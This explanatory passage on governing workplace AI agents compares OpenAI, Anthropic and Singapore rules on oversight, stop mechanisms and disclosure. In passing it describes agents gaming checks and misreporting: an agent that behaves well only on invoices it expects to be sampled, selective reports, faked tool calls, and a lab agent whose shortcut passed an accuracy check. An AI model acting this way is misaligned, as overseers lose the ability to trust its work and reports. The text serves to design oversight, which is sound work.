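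Deviations and failures should come first in the report, because the manager may have to stop reading after the first few lines.

The agent should behave the same way whether or not anyone observes it, because otherwise the manager cannot judge the rest of its work from a sample. If she checks 50 of 2,000 invoices, an agent that could tell in advance which ones she would check might get those right and the other 1,950 wrong. After-the-fact review has an advantage because she can choose her sample after the run, when the agent can no longer adapt to it. Choosing the sample late does not help if the agent has learned that nobody ever checks a certain kind of invoice.

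Somebody should be able to stop the agent, and any sub-agents it has started, by a route that it cannot block, so that a person who learns of an error at midnight can keep it from continuing. Stopping an agent can leave a task half finished. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of an agent halted after sending two of five invitations to a meeting. It suggests that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a message warning the two invitees that the meeting may not happen. The invoice agent's fallback could be a list of payments it had scheduled but not yet entered in the ledger.

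Finally, a task should end when nobody is responsible for it. Suppose an agent's permission to run expires after T days unless its owner renews it. If the owner leaves at a random point in that period, the agent runs without an owner for T/2 days on average, or 15 days with monthly renewal and 3.5 days with weekly renewal. Shorter periods reduce the unowned work but require more renewals, and an owner who must renew forty agents every morning will soon do it out of habit. The manufacturer can avoid most of this trade-off by automatically suspending an agent as soon as its owner's staff account closes.

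### What the published rules require

OpenAI's 2023 paper addresses the companies and people who build, deploy and use agents. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model itself should behave. A third set of rules, ten principles for managing agents, came out of an international meeting of AI safety researchers, officials and companies in Singapore in May 2026. The table compares all three with the eight principles above.

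| Principle | OpenAI, 2023 | Claude's constitution, 2026 | Singapore meeting, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner knows it is running | Deployers may need to keep track of roughly which agents they run | Claude may close the work, or seek attention, if no human seems aware of it | Companies can establish which agent acted, and for whom |
| Identity | Optional identifier, with anonymity in many cases | Claude never denies being an AI to somebody who sincerely asks | Unique, verifiable identifier |
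| Independent record | Deployer gives the user a ledger of actions | Claude does not evade monitoring | Log protected against tampering; monitoring that does not rely on the agent's reports |
| Unrequested reports | Ledger available for the user to consult | Claude reports rogue behaviour by AI systems unasked | Consequential decisions flagged to users |
| Failures first | Open question: how users can spot the likely mistakes | Claude is honest about its mistakes, in no set order | No set order |
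| Same behaviour unobserved | No rule | Explicit rule | Research goal: tests that work even if the model recognises them |
| Someone can stop it | User can always shut it down, with its sub-agents | Claude does not undermine legitimate efforts to stop it | Stop mechanism that the agent cannot tamper with |
| Ends without an owner | Optional time-out until a human reauthorises it | Claude may bring the work to an orderly close | Retirement of agents left to future work |

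The rules differ most on identity. OpenAI wanted to keep identifiers optional to limit surveillance, and suggested that outsiders demand them for high-stakes dealings, such as those involving money or private data. The Singapore principles treat an identifier as a basic requirement. A company's agent that pays suppliers would end up with an identifier under either approach, and the disagreement mainly concerns private individuals.

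The Singapore definition of auditability requires that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during the work and afterwards. The price agent could meet this definition even though the head of purchasing doesn't know its log exists, because the log is complete and she is entitled to read it. An auditable agent therefore also needs a named owner and reports that reach that person.

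Rules for the model and rules for the company also fail in different ways, so neither can replace the other. A perfectly honest model could still run the collections agent's mailbox if the company gave it a human name and no customer asked whether it was human. The stock agent could still send selective reports to a company that keeps excellent logs.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists ways to reduce the harm from a model's errors, including controlling side effects, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. It also tells models to act within an agreed scope of autonomy, and requires each scope to include a shutdown timer or an equivalent. This is stricter than the 2023 paper, which left time-outs optional for deployers. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI said it expects models working as agents to fill in missing details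 themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. OpenAI revised the spec on 18 August 2026, adding a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The notes mention no change to the rules on autonomy, although they also refer to a few other small changes.

Publishing a rule does not show that a model follows it. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, one of OpenAI's coding models, discusses how to avoid destroying data but does not clearly include a test of whether the model stays within an agreed scope. The faked tool calls in the Hugging Face case illustrate why a company should not rely on such rules alone.

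### Notices, privacy and confidential work

People ignore notices that arrive constantly, just as they stop reading permission prompts. If the invoice agent sent a separate message about each of its forty guesses, the manager would learn to delete them. Passi and Singh recommend "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, which means showing people the signs of a failure while they can still act on them. For a night run, this could mean one morning report, plus an urgent message only when waiting would make matters worse and somebody is on duty to act. The company should set the rules for what to leave out, or the manager will be in the position of the stock agent's reader.

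Openness can also expose private data. OpenAI warned in 2023 that people who expect monitoring may censor themselves, and that governments could use monitoring to control people. A company can avoid much of the conflict between openness and privacy by deciding separately who is entitled to know that an agent exists, who is entitled to know its identity, and who is entitled to see the content of its work. A customer who receives an email from the collections agent should learn that software wrote it, which company is responsible and how to reach a person, but she does not need to see what other customers owe.

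The harder case is a private individual who has an agent look for, say, an addiction clinic. If every website could demand the agent's identifier, somebody could link the searches together. OpenAI's compromise of anonymity by default seems right for such cases, but when an anonymous agent damages a small website, the site's operator may have nobody to contact.

Some secrecy is legitimate. Suppose the manufacturer suspects that somebody in accounts is inventing suppliers and taking the payments. The finance director might have an agent search a year of records without telling the department, including its manager, who would normally be entitled to know what any agent does with her ledger. This need not be hidden operation if she has no right to be told during the search. The director should still tell somebody who neither ordered the search nor carries it out, such as the external auditor,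 and that person should be able to stop it. The search should also have an end date, after which the department learns of it unless the law forbids it.

The test requires a company to name the people it is keeping uninformed and give a reason for each. It does not determine who is entitled to know. Reasonable people disagree about how much warning employees should get before an agent examines their work, and the law differs between countries.

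### When disclosure shifts the blame

A company can also use disclosure to protect itself. Once the manager has received the morning report, her employer or the agent's developer can claim that she knew about every problem in it. Passi and Singh call people in this position "moral crumple zones", a term from Elish's 2019 study of accidents involving automated systems. The person absorbs blame for failures that others caused, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Passi and Singh cite OpenAI's 2025 announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, which told users "you're always in control". In their view, a person can intervene effectively only if she understands what the system can and cannot do, can observe what it did, and has real control over it, none of which a stop button or a report provides on its own.

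An example from a computational biology laboratory shows how much a reviewer may need in order to catch an agent's mistake. The laboratory was testing agents on recordings of fruit flies. The agent had to work out each fly's average speed with a light on and with it off, then average the results across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the accepted range and passed. The team noticed the error only when it examined how the agent had reached the answer. Its members knew the correct method, had the records and were being paid to look for such failures. An ordinary user may have none of these advantages and might have endorsed the result.

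One laboratory cannot show how often people take the blame for agents' failures, and these researchers were studying agents rather than relying on them for routine work. The objection is still strong, because a company benefits from blaming the report's reader even if it never intended to. But it is a reason to give people more than a report, rather than to withhold the report. A manager who never heard about the forty guesses would be no better able to correct them, and her employer might blame her anyway.

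She can fairly be held responsible only for what she has the means to act on. Suppose the report lists the forty guesses and 640 discounted payments. Checking them all at three minutes each would take her 34 hours. If the company allows her half an hour, it cannot reasonably claim that she accepted every payment. The company should record how much time she had and which items she opened, so that later investigators can see what it asked of her.

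Passi and Singh want organisations that deploy agents to specify who can halt one, cancel its credentials, demand a rerun or challenge a result, and to treat this work as part of those people's jobs. They also advise organisations to secure access to the supplier's logs, and the right to an independent review, before adopting an agent. They ask developers to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Spreading responsibility this way could let the developer, the employer and the manager each blame the others. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by naming one person for each of these powers in its register of agents. If it cannot find anyone with the time, knowledge and authority to be responsible for an agent, it should not start that agent.
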